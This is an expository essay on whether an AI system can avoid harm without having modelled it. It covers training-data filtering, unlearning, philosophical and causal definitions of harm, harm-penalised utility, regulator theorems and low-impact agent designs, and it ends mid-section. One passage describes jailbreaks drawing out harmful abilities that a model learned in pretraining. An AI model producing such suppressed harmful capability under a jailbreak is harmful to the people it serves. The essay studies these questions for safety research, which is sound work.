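# Can a system that has never modelled harm avoid causing it?

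## The argument that avoiding harm requires knowing what it is

AI alignment is the field concerned with getting artificial systems to do what people want, and nearly everyone wants them not to hurt people. Researchers disagree about how much a system has to know about harm to avoid causing it. Some think a system is safest if it never learns about harm, while others think it cannot avoid what it cannot recognise. "Harm" here means making someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. Philosophers dispute that definition, but it is adequate for setting out the argument.

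Suppose a company trains a kitchen assistant only on recordings of meals that went well, in which the guests ate the food and nobody fell ill. Suppose for now that none of the recordings shows a cook working around an allergy. A host then tells the assistant that a guest has a peanut allergy and asks it to cook for her. In the recordings, people who mentioned an ingredient before dinner nearly always wanted it, and guests praised the peanut satay. So the assistant may well serve her satay. It may instead serve roast chicken and avoid harming her, but only by chance, because it has learned nothing that would let it distinguish the dangerous meal from the safe one.

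Most of the systems in this debate are language models, which developers train in two stages. In pretraining, the model works through an enormous amount of text and predicts each next token, which is a word or part of one. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more likely. In post-training, developers shape how the model behaves, for instance by training it further on sample answers or by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Filtering means removing chosen material from the training data before pretraining begins, as the kitchen company did when it threw out every dinner that ended badly. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes filtering out toxic text as common practice.

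A filter can remove more than harmful content. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and tested the filtering strategies described in them. The strategies reduced harmful content, but they also made groups vulnerable to discrimination more under-represented in the data. The same would happen in the kitchen, since people with allergies were presumably present more often at the dinners that went wrong. By discarding those recordings, the company discards much of its data on the guests its assistant is most likely to hurt.

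### Two views of what a model should learn

*Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, a blog post written as a final project for BlueDot Impact's AI alignment course, argues for keeping harmful content out of training data. It proposes using an existing language model to score every piece of data for an unwanted property, such as deception. Developers would drop the pieces that score above a high threshold and have the model rewrite those that score above a lower one. The goal is models that are "inherently safer because they never learn these harmful behaviors". The post's reasoning is that if a model learns harmful abilities in pretraining and developers only later train it not to show them, the abilities remain. A jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round that later training) may then bring them out, but it could not bring out abilities the model never learned. The author had not trained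 a model to test this and invites others to do so.

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* that removing all risky text from training data limits a model's ability to recognise harmful content and respond to it properly, and that a model cannot develop this ability from clean data alone. A model trained without examples of abuse would be poorly equipped to moderate a forum or detect attempts to manipulate it.

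The two positions overlap. The blogger concedes that a model trained on data without any deceptive language might become worse at detecting deception, and calls for experiments to measure that loss against the gain in safety. Wang and colleagues, like the blogger, don't want models to produce toxic text. Their method leaves risky tokens in the text the model reads but trains it to predict only the harmless tokens, including those that follow risky ones. To predict those well, the model has to interpret what came before. In the kitchen, this would mean showing the assistant a recording of a disastrous dinner and training it to predict what the doctor says on arrival, but not to copy the cook. The two sides disagree about whether a developer can get the knowledge without the behaviour, and about what to give up if that is impossible.

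### Not knowing how, and not knowing that it is bad

Much of the confusion in this area comes from using "ignorant of harm" for two different conditions. One is ignorance of means, where a system does not know how a harm comes about, such as how someone would make a weapon. The other is ignorance of harm itself, where a system does not know that an outcome is bad for someone, or has no category for such outcomes at all.

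The kitchen assistant can know the means of harm without knowing what harm is, or the reverse. An assistant trained in immunology could predict that peanut protein will set off the guest's immune system, that her airway will swell, and that she will stop breathing. If it gives this no more importance than the temperature at which onions brown, it knows the means perfectly but is ignorant of the harm. Another assistant might treat a guest's death as the worst thing that can happen in a kitchen and be ignorant only of the means, because it has never learned that peanuts can kill.

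*Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs*, a research agenda posted on the forum LessWrong, divides what developers might want to remove from a model into facts, such as the ingredients and steps for making a weapon of terror, and tendencies, such as dishonesty. A commenter replied that some capabilities are neither, because programming skill doesn't reduce to a list of facts but still seems possible to remove. Removing facts about making weapons takes away knowledge of how to cause harm, but removing a tendency to lie may leave intact the knowledge of what a lie is.

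*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering text related to biological threats out of pretraining data can produce models that lack the dangerous knowledge and resist later tampering, whereas experiments with filtering for toxicity had not given the same durable protection. It hypothesizes that this is because toxicity and compliance with harmful requests are propensities, which a model can exhibit without precise knowledge. Making a weapon takes many exact steps, while any fluent speaker can improvise an insult. If the hypothesis is right, success at filtering out weapon-making is evidence about the effects of not knowing how to cause harm, but offers little evidence about whether a model would be safer if it had no notion of harm.

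### From modelling harm to caring about it

Five further terms are easily confused. A system has *modelled* harm if it has learned, or a designer has given it, anything that predicts or describes cases of harm, whether through data, experience or instruction. An assistant that memorised twelve recordings of allergic reactions well enough to replay any of them would meet this definition, even if nothing inside it marked what the twelve have in common. It would not be *representing* harm, because a representation of harm is an internal state that varies with whether something is harmful and that the system can use.

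The bar for having modelled harm is low, so few real language models fall below it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) describes a filter called HarmFormer, which labels a web page safe, topical or toxic under each of five categories of harm. Topical pages discuss harm without being harmful; a hospital's page on severe allergic reactions would presumably be one. If developers remove the toxic pages and keep the topical ones, a model trained on what remains will still have modelled a great deal of harm. They could fairly call that model "clean", but it is not ignorant of harm in the sense the argument below requires.

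*Recognising* harm means telling harmful cases from harmless ones, including cases the system has not seen before. A system can represent harm and still fail to recognise it. Suppose an assistant has an internal signal that rises whenever a dish would make the guest ill, and that it developed this signal in training because it helped predict how soon a recording would break off. When asked which dishes on a new menu are safe for the guest, the assistant may answer from the names of the dishes without using the signal.

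A better assistant might correctly identify the satay as harmful but cook it anyway because it is next on the evening's list, so it recognises the harm without *avoiding* it. Avoiding harm means only not causing it, which is why serving the roast chicken by luck counts. Reliable avoidance means continuing not to cause harm across new situations, and not by luck. Even an assistant that reliably avoids harm may not *care* about it. It might leave out the peanuts every time because its makers penalised it for serving them to guests with allergies, and start serving them again if the penalty were removed. Caring about the harm, in the sense used here, means that the harm to the guest counts against the dish in its own right.

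### The argument

With the terms in place, the case against keeping a system ignorant takes three premises.

1. A system reliably avoids harm only if it can tell harmful options from harmless ones.
2. It can tell them apart only if it represents harm.
3. It comes to represent harm only by modelling cases of harm.

So a system that has never modelled harm cannot reliably avoid causing it.

The argument is valid, meaning that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be too. Let *A* stand for reliable avoidance, *T* for telling the options apart, *R* for representing harm and *M* for having modelled it. Each premise states a necessary condition: *A → T*, *T → R* and *R → M*. Together they give *A → M*, which is equivalent to *not-M → not-A*. In the kitchen example, an assistant that has modelled no cases of harm has no representation of harm, by (3). Without one, it can't tell the satay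 from the chicken in the way that matters, by (2). It therefore can't reliably avoid harming the guest, by (1), and if the guest is unharmed, that is luck.

The conclusion is only that nobody can count on the ignorant assistant to avoid hurting people, though it may never hurt anyone. An assistant that has modelled harm may still be unsafe, because every link in the argument is a necessary but not sufficient condition. For example, an assistant could recognise the satay and still serve it without contradicting any of the three premises.

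Isaac Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* (1957) illustrates how ignorance can defeat a rule against harm. Asimov's robots obey a First Law that forbids them to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The detective Elijah Baley objects that this misstates the law, since a robot can break it unknowingly. He rewords it: "A robot may do nothing that, to its knowledge, will harm a human being". He qualifies the clause on inaction in the same way. A murderer can therefore order a robot to put poison in someone's food, provided the robot doesn't know it is poison. He can also split the job among several robots so that none of them knows enough about it to recognise that it will cause harm.

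Baley's wording forbids an action only when the robot knows that the action will do harm. The less the robot knows about which actions do harm, the fewer actions the amended law forbids, and a robot with no notion of harm complies with it whatever it does. Adding stricter rules of the same form wouldn't help, because they wouldn't forbid that robot from doing anything either.

Baley's robots, though, do know something about harm. They have a strong aversion to human death, but they don't know that the powder is poisonous. This ignorance of means can prevent some harms and enable others. An assistant that doesn't know how to poison anyone can't give a murderer instructions, but it can still help one who already has the poison and needs someone to stir it in. To tell harmful options from harmless ones, a system needs to know both what an action will cause and that the result is bad. For example,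 it needs to know that peanuts will close this guest's throat and that a closed throat is bad for her.

### Where each premise is open to attack

One objection to premise (1) is that a system can avoid harm by tracking something else. An assistant that cooks only what a guest has eaten before, and otherwise asks, will rarely hurt her, though it checks only whether a dish is familiar. Researchers have designed conservative agents on roughly this principle, to avoid large, irreversible or unprecedented effects whether or not anybody knows them to be bad. Whether such caution is reliable depends on how often familiar actions cause harm.

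The problem with premise (2) is that a system may be able to avoid harm by tracking a stand-in for it. An assistant given a list of forbidden ingredients may separate the dangerous dishes from the safe ones by representing only what is on the list, without representing harm. A defender of the premise will answer that the list fails as soon as the guest reacts to something that isn't on it, and that only a system tracking the harm itself would adapt. An opponent will reply that every representation is a stand-in of some sort, and that nobody has more than a good enough one.

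The argument also depends on what "tell apart" means, since the phrase links the first two premises. If it describes only behaviour, so that a system tells two dishes apart whenever it reliably serves one and not the other, then (1) is close to true by definition and (2) needs defending. If it describes an internal judgement that this dish would harm her, then (2) is close to true by definition and (1) needs defending. Both premises will seem obvious to someone who takes the phrase behaviourally in (1) and internally in (2), but the argument then proves nothing because the phrase has changed meaning.

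The objection to premise (3) is that a system might be able to form a representation of harm without meeting a single case of it, using what it knows about bodies or what people go out of their way to do. The company's recordings might have included successful dinners at which a cook asked about allergies and scrubbed a pan before starting. Those dinners carry information about harm even though nobody was harmed. The premise is also easier to satisfy than it looks, because modelling includes instruction. A host who tells the assistant "peanuts could kill her, and that would be terrible for her" has described a case of harm to it. Used against filtering, the argument establishes at most that a system needs some knowledge of harm, not that it needs a large archive of recordings in which guests are poisoned.

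The doubt about where such knowledge could start is much older than computers. In Plato's *Meno*, translated by W.R.M. Lamb in 1924, Meno has made countless speeches about virtue, but when Socrates questions him, he finds that he cannot say what virtue is. Socrates says that he doesn't know either and proposes that they look into it together. Meno asks how anyone can look for a thing whose nature he doesn't know at all. Even if you stumble on it, he asks, "how will you know it is the thing you did not know?" Haslanger, in *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry*, a handout for an MIT philosophy course, sets out the dilemma that Socrates makes of this. A man cannot search for what he knows, because he already has it, or for what he doesn't know, because he doesn't know what to look for.

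Socrates' version leaves out recognition, which is the part that matters in the kitchen. An ignorant assistant told to watch for anything that might harm the guest could look straight at her swelling face without recognising it as what the instruction meant. But the puzzle has full force only if knowing is all or nothing. In a note to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Meno*, the translator raises this point about a Greek phrase earlier in the dialogue that means something like "absolutely nothing at all". An assistant that knows nothing at all about harm may be stuck, but one that knows guests want some things and refuses others on their behalf, or knows that cooks rush to a pan when it catches fire, has somewhere to begin. It is not obvious that any of this amounts to having modelled harm.

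## What harm is, and what a system must model to track it

According to premise (2), a system can tell harmful options from harmless ones only if it represents harm. How much it must model to do that depends on what harm is. The working definition, making someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, is a loose version of what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) states it more exactly. An event is overall harmful for a person if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur than she is as a result of it. That world differs from ours only as much as it must for the event not to occur.

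To decide whether the satay harmed the guest, you need to know how she is now, how she would have been without it, and how good or bad each of those states is for her. A recording of the dinner shows at most how she is now.

Simpler definitions of harm require less information but have clear counterexamples. One is that harming someone means leaving her worse off than she was before. But a patient whose disease is advancing may be sicker after a treatment that slowed it, and few people would say the doctor harmed her. Another is that harming someone means causing her to be in a bad state, such as pain, disease or death. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) object in *Counterfactual harm* that a thief who takes half of a lottery winner's money has harmed him, even though having half a jackpot isn't a bad state. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* combines the two ideas, so that harm consists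 in either losing well-being or the presence of ill-being. It also separates suffering a harm from being harmed by someone, which presumably means the patient has suffered a harm that the doctor didn't inflict.

### Cannonballs and golf clubs

The counterfactual account has trouble with harms that pre-empt other harms. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses an example by the philosopher Ben Bradley in which Batman drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if the heart attack hadn't, so he is no worse off for the heart attack, and the account implies that it was harmless. The paper also describes a military drone that bombs a refugee camp when rebels in a neighbouring camp were about to massacre the refugees. The refugees would have died either way, but it seems clear that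 the drone harmed them.

The account also seems to imply that failing to benefit someone always harms them. For example, Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on this account Batman has harmed him.

Bradley concluded in *Doing Away with Harm* (2012) that the notion of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions. Hanna, however, defends the counterfactual account against both objections, and Rabenberg, in *Harm* (2015), accepts five of Bradley's seven tests for a theory of harm, rejects several existing theories and makes a modest case for a different one. If Bradley is right, premise (2) is harder to defend, because it requires a system to represent something with no single nature. A system might do better to represent several narrower notions,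 such as pain, illness and the loss of something owed, without ever combining them.

The golf clubs example is a weaker objection once we specify what an action is compared with. Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action, which might be doing nothing, giving a placebo or following clinical guidelines. If Batman owes Robin nothing, the default is to keep the clubs, so keeping them causes no harm because the action is being compared with itself. In their version of the case, a clerk in a golf shop refuses to hand over clubs that the customer has already paid for. The default there is to hand them over, so refusing harms the customer.

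Beckers and colleagues make the same point with a customer who decides not to tip. An American waiter depends on tips and almost always gets one, so the customer has arguably harmed him. In much of Europe, a waiter does not expect a tip, and the customer has merely failed to do him a favour. The two cases can have the same causal structure, and the money can be worth the same to both waiters, but they differ in what each waiter was entitled to expect. A system could therefore model every cause and effect, along with how well off each waiter is, and still miss the difference.

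### A definition built on causation

Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead of a default action, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the person concerned. By their definition, an action harms someone if the outcome is worse for her than the default utility, and if the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. Their test for causation goes beyond whether the outcome would have happened anyway, because it lets the analyst hold some facts at their actual values while changing the action. In Batman's case, he was already dead from a heart attack when the cannonball struck, so they hold fixed that the cannonball didn't kill him. If the heart attack is removed and that fact is kept, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death and harmed him.

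They apply the definition to a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car within eight seconds. The manufacturer's standard allows a driver ten seconds to react, so the car steers into the safety fence instead and injures Bob, who is behind the wheel. The collision would have injured him more severely. Suppose no injury is worth 1, the injury from the fence 0.5 and the injury from the collision 0, with no injury as the default. The car then harmed Bob, but not strictly, because strict harm also requires that the alternative would have turned out no worse. Bob objects that the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved round the obstacle unhurt. If the model includes that option, and Bob is right about his driving, the car did strictly harm him. So the manufacturer and Bob can agree on the definition and still disagree about what the car could have done.

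Richens and colleagues think this definition counts too many things as harm. They imagine an officer on a riverbank who sees one of his soldiers drowning. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays put and the soldier dies, as he would have if the officer had attempted a rescue. But if we hold fixed that the sharpshooter waiting for a rescue never fired, a rescue would have succeeded. The officer's inaction therefore counts as a cause of the death, and by the causal definition he harmed the soldier.

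Richens and colleagues' treatment of pre-emption also has a drawback. Suppose Alice steals one dollar from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing two. In a second case, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. The same equations describe both cases, yet people tend intuitively to condemn the theft and excuse the shot. Richens and colleagues get both verdicts by ignoring Alice's effect on Eve when they assess the theft and counting it when they assess the shot. They regard these as different questions about harm and leave the analyst to choose between them. A system that had to choose for itself would need some grasp of why the effect on Eve matters in only one of the cases.

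### The formula and the two treatments

Richens and colleagues quantify harm with a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes and unobserved chance factors. You can use the model to ask what would have happened to a particular patient under another action, keeping her chance factors the same and changing only the action.

Let *a* be the action taken, *a₀* the default action, *x* the circumstances, *y* the outcome and *U* the person's utility. The harm that the action did, once the outcome is known, is

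h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y′ | a, x, y) · max{0, U(a₀, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum runs over every outcome *y′* that might have followed the default action, each weighted by its probability given what actually happened. The maximum keeps only the cases in which the person would have been better off under the default. Benefit, *b*, has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. To estimate the harm of an action before taking it, you average *h* over its possible outcomes.

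The paper's main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, who are allergic to it. If survival is worth 1, death is worth 0, and the default is no treatment, then expected harm is the probability that treatment kills a patient who would have lived without it.

To calculate expected harm, Richens and colleagues assume that three independent traits determine whether a patient survives. Half of patients are robust enough to recover without treatment, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. A patient on treatment 1 dies only if she is resistant and not robust, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A patient on treatment 2 dies only if she is allergic, which also has a probability of 0.2. Both treatments therefore save 80% of patients.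 But everyone who dies on treatment 1 would have died without it, so its expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills patients who are both robust and allergic, and who would have recovered without it, so its expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive, and would have survived untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Survive only because of the treatment | 30 | 40 |
| Die because of the treatment | 0 | 10 |
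| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |

Richens and colleagues prove that the gain in expected utility from taking an action instead of the default always equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm:

E[U | a] − E[U | a₀] = E[b | a] − E[h | a]

Expected benefit minus expected harm is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2. Both equal 0.3, the difference between 80% survival and 50%. A system that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between them, and will accept any amount of extra harm in return for the same amount of extra benefit.

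To build a system that isn't indifferent, they replace the utility *U* with a harm-penalised utility,

V = U − λh

where λ sets how averse to harm the system is. Treatment 1 now scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so treatment 1 wins for any λ above zero. At λ = 1 the system accepts an extra unit of expected harm only for two extra units of expected benefit.

Disliking harm in this sense differs from disliking risk. In another example, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to twenty, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by twenty, so a $100 loss becomes a $2,000 loss. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the $10 trade, however large or small the penalty.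 If the penalty is large enough, it cancels the investment, because it treats market fluctuations as if it had caused them. The harm-averse assistant makes the trade once λ is above about 12, since the trade can't leave Alice worse off than leaving her money alone.

The penalty can also reduce harm with little loss of benefit. Richens and colleagues applied it to a published model of how patients respond to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic. With λ at 100, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. Lowering the dose could cut expected harm by 90% and the treatment's effect by only 2%.

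All these figures depend on which action is treated as the default. If the guidelines call for treatment 1 and a doctor gives a patient nothing, the expected harm relative to treatment 1 is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, the share of patients the treatment would have saved. For a passer-by with no duty of care, the default is to do nothing, so the same inaction causes no harm.

Beckers and colleagues object that when a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient dies of a rare allergic reaction, the obvious default is the prescription that killed him, so the formula gives no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison and implies no approval, and that anyone asking whether the drug itself did harm should compare it with no treatment. That seems right, but it means the kitchen assistant must know which comparison people have in mind before it can judge whether the satay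 was harmful. If satay is the standard dish and the assistant uses that as its default, then serving it to the guest with the allergy does no harm by the formula.

### Why outcome statistics are not enough

The figure of 0.1 also assumes that robustness and allergy are independent. If every allergic patient were robust, treatment 2 would kill twenty of every hundred patients, all of whom would otherwise have lived. If no allergic patient were robust, it would kill only people who would have died anyway. A clinical trial would record 80% survival in both cases and could not tell them apart, because no patient can both take the treatment and go without it. Based on survival figures alone, the harm of either treatment could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Distinguishing their harm requires knowing how they work.

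The same obstacle appears in decision support. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) studied systems that shortlist answers to a classification problem and require a human expert to choose from the list. Such a system does harm when the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with its help. Estimating how often this happens requires assumptions beyond the data. One is that an expert who succeeds with a longer list would also have succeeded with a shorter one that still contained the right answer. Under that assumption, harm occurs exactly when the shortlist omits the right answer and the expert would have chosen it alone. No experiment can test the assumption, because it compares what one person would have done under two conditions. A weaker assumption about average success rates is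 testable, but it gives only upper and lower bounds on harm. In data from two studies with human participants, Straitouri and colleagues found a trade-off between accuracy and harm.

Richens and colleagues derive a general theorem from this gap between outcome statistics and harm. They call an objective factual if a system can evaluate it from circumstances, actions and outcomes alone. Expected utility and rewards learned from human feedback are both factual. An action is strictly harmful if some other action offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. They prove that for any factual objective, there is some change in the environment after which pursuing that objective leads to strictly harmful actions, even if the system retrains in the new environment.

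An example shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose a doctor must choose between treatments 2 and 3, which each save 80% of patients, and treatment 3 has an expected harm of 0.1. In one hospital, allergy to treatment 2 affects only robust patients, so its expected harm is 0.2 and treatment 3 is better. In another, the allergy affects only patients who would have died anyway, so its expected harm is 0 and treatment 2 is better. The survival rates are the same in both hospitals, so a factual objective gives each treatment the same score in both. If it scores one treatment higher, that treatment is the more harmful choice in one of the hospitals. If it scores them equally, the system can still pick the more harmful one.

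The result applies to single decisions in which no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. It also requires that, for the default action and at least two others, the person's utility depends to some degree on the outcome, so that she doesn't, for example, prefer dying treated to surviving untreated. Richens and colleagues write that agents with factual objectives are "guaranteed" to pursue harmful policies after certain shifts, but they prove only that such shifts exist, not how often they occur in real environments.

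The proof also has the agent choose between options that don't include simply taking the default action. Without this restriction, an objective that rewards only the default action would be a counterexample. It is factual, but it never leads to strictly harmful actions, because the formula assigns the default zero harm and no alternative can have less. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an agent that avoids harm by always taking the default action, although such an agent may be of little use.

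The harm-penalised utility, by contrast, never favours a strictly harmful action in any environment, as long as λ is above zero and the system calculates harm from a correct causal model. This guarantee does not hold if the model is out of date. Richens and colleagues accept that designers are unlikely to have the true model in complex settings, and suggest penalising an upper bound on harm instead. But the upper bound calculated from survival figures is 0.2 for both treatments, so a system using it would again treat them alike.

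### Whether the comparison is worth making

Some statisticians think decision-makers should drop the counterfactual comparison. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that it can rank options in a circle. They imagine three ways of managing latent tuberculosis and six outcomes, ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects). Without treatment, one patient in six dies within a year and the rest still have latent disease. On strong antibiotics, half are cured with side effects and half develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis. On weak antibiotics, one in six is cured without side effects and the rest develop a less resistant form.

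One way to compare the options is to take them in pairs and count only how many patients would do better on one than on the other. Between a half and two-thirds of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and between a half and two-thirds do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet between two-thirds and five-sixths do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. A hospital that switched from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, because each switch helped at least as many patients as it harmed, would end up with a drug that harms most patients compared with no treatment.

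This example counts how many patients lose but leaves out how much each loses. The formula of Richens and colleagues includes the size of the loss, and a hospital using it with a positive λ couldn't cycle through the treatments in this way. It would switch only when expected benefit exceeded expected harm. By the decomposition, each switch would then raise expected utility, which can't keep rising through a cycle that ends at the treatment it started from. In the tuberculosis example, all three options have the same expected utility, 3.5, so the hospital would never switch.

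Sawant and Stensrud prefer a definition they call interventionist harm, which exists when a treatment has lower expected utility than the standard treatment. By that definition, neither treatment in the earlier example is harmful, and neither is better than the other. A patient who knows nothing about her own traits might agree, since she has an 80% chance of survival on either. Richens and colleagues hold that it matters whether a patient dies from the disease or from the treatment. To track interventionist harm, a system must know how often each outcome follows each action and how good each outcome is. To track counterfactual harm, the kind Richens and colleagues describe, it also needs a causal model of what would have happened to the same people otherwise.

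Every version of the mathematics requires a utility function, *U*, and takes it as given. *U* already encodes that death is worse than survival, and by how much. Beckers and colleagues add that someone must decide whose utility to use, since a parent and a child may disagree about whether refusing the child ice cream does any harm. A system with no prior notion of harm can calculate it from a causal model, a default and a utility function. But whoever supplied the utility function has already told the system what is bad for the person, which is a large part of what a system that has never modelled harm was supposed to lack.

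### Whether good control requires a model

A system might keep people safe without calculating any of this. A thermostat keeps a room comfortable, presumably without a model of comfort. The best-known argument that successful control needs some kind of model comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. It appears in Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*.

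Conant and Ashby proved something narrower than their title suggests. A regulator acts on a system to keep some outcome steady, as an oven control does with temperature. They measured its success by the entropy of the outcome, which is low when the outcome is nearly always the same. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises the theorem, the simplest of the regulators that minimise this entropy respond to each state of the system with one fixed action. Being a model here means only that the regulator's actions are a function of the system's states. An oven control that heats whenever the oven is too cool and stops whenever it is too hot would be a model in this sense.

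*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original good regulator theorem covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex, so it leaves open whether every good regulator is a model. The original theorem also assumes perfect knowledge of the system's state and deterministic mappings, as *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) notes. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) judges that such premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings and that the theorem has little immediate use for neural networks. The theorem has even less to do with harm, because it measures regulation by low entropy, meaning how consistent the outcomes are, so a kitchen assistant that made every guest ill in exactly the same way would count as a perfect regulator.

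Virgo and colleagues prove a version of the good regulator theorem that covers every successful regulator, including those that observe only part of their surroundings. Whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an outside observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them based on what it senses. But they allow the model to be trivial. If an assistant's makers have removed everything but chicken and rice from the pantry, the assistant will never trigger a peanut allergy, and an observer need not attribute any beliefs about allergies to it. Premise (2) requires more, because a representation of harm must be inside the assistant and usable by it.

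More recent theorems concern performance across many situations, which is closer to what reliable avoidance means. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that is told how its environment has changed and responds with a new policy. It proves that if the agent's policies stay close to optimal across a large enough range of changes, an observer can use them to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the variables that influence the agent's utility. For a perfectly optimal agent, the reconstruction is exact in almost all environments. The proof assumes that the best decision varies from one situation to another, and that the agent's choice doesn't alter the chance variables on which its utility depends, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't alter the weather.

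A cook's choices affect what happens in a guest's body, so the theorem applies to the kitchen only if the modeller builds that effect into the utility function. Suppose the modeller does so, and an assistant must please guests in every kind of kitchen, with new ingredients and new allergies. If guests who collapse give no praise, the assistant will have to learn what makes them collapse. An assistant that has only ever worked in one kitchen doesn't need to learn this, because it can rely on habits that happen to suit that kitchen.

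*General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), by Richens, Abel and colleagues, replaces the requirement that the environment change with a requirement that the agent be competent at many goals. The environment has fixed rules and a finite number of states, and the agent can observe its state fully and get from any state to any other. If the agent achieves goals with several steps, such as reaching one state and then another, at close to the best possible success rate, then its choices contain an approximate model of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. An observer can extract this model by offering the agent a choice of goals. For example, the agent might bet on whether an outcome will occur at most *k* times in *n* attempts or more than *k* times. The value of *k* at which it changes its bet shows the probability it is in effect using. The estimates become more accurate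 as the agent becomes more competent and can handle longer goals. An agent that is good only at one-step goals need not contain such a model.

Both proofs recover the model from the agent's behaviour. They don't show that the agent stores the model in any particular form, or that anyone would find it by inspecting the agent's internals. Still, they give premise (2) some support, since an agent that performs well enough across enough situations must have information about what causes what. An assistant probably couldn't reliably keep guests safe in unfamiliar kitchens without information about what makes people ill.

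That information can be present without any concept of harm. Suppose the theorem about general agents applies to an assistant that can carry out any sequence of kitchen goals. An observer could then recover from its choices how likely peanuts are to make this guest collapse. But the theorem assumes competence at every goal in the class, and if the guest's collapse is one of the states, causing it is one of the goals. The assistant relies on the same probabilities whether someone asks it to prevent the collapse or cause it, so those probabilities alone can't mark the collapse as bad for her.

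Premise (2) therefore needs more than these theorems provide. To judge that the predicted collapse would be a harm, the assistant needs something to compare it with and some measure of how well things go for the guest. Without them, it can track only a stand-in for harm, such as whether a dish contains a forbidden ingredient.

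## Avoiding harm without a definition of it

A kitchen assistant that never touched anything would not poison anyone, even with no notion of what is good or bad for a guest. Designers of conservative agents try to keep some of that safety in a machine that still makes dinner. They build it to avoid a broader category than harm, such as large changes or unprecedented events, and hope that this category includes most serious harm. If this works, premise (1) is false, because a system could reliably avoid harm without telling harmful options from harmless ones.

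### Penalising change

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) consider a powerful AI with the goal of curing someone's cancer. Killing her and destroying every cell in her body would achieve it. The usual remedy is to add prohibitions to the goal, but the list has to grow as the AI becomes able to do more. They propose giving the AI a general reason to leave the world alone:

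U = u − μR

Here *u* measures progress on the task, *R* measures the AI's impact, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. Because *u* has an upper bound and *R* does not, no amount of success at the task can outweigh a large enough impact.

To measure *R*, the AI compares the world in which someone switched it on (*X*) with the world in which nobody did (*¬X*). Since any action at all rearranges atoms, the comparison has to ignore most differences. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world by billions of coarse features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. If *V* is one combination of values for all these features, then

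R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

The hope is that no AI could take over the world without disturbing some of the features, even though none of them refers to harm. Using probabilities keeps the AI from being penalised for flukes. In one example, an AI gives a capricious voter apricots for breakfast instead of biscuits, and partly because of this he swings a close election. The AI couldn't have foreseen that, so its choice of breakfast hardly changes the probabilities.

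Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that people really want low *negative* impact, but they penalise all impact because nobody can list the negative kinds in advance.

### Counting what becomes unreachable

A different measure of impact looks at what the agent could still bring about. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, score how easily an agent can get from one state of its environment to another. The score, *reach(x, y)*, is 1 if *x* and *y* are the same state, falls with the number of steps between them, and is 0 if the agent can never get from *x* to *y*. The penalty for being in state *s* instead of a baseline state *s′* is the average loss of reachability over all the states in the set *S*:

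d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max{0, reach(s′, y) − reach(s, y)}

Relative reachability sums over every state *y*, so the penalty rises with each vase the agent breaks, because each breakage makes more states unreachable. If the penalty depended only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline, an agent that had broken one vase would already have the maximum penalty and no reason to spare the other ninety-nine.

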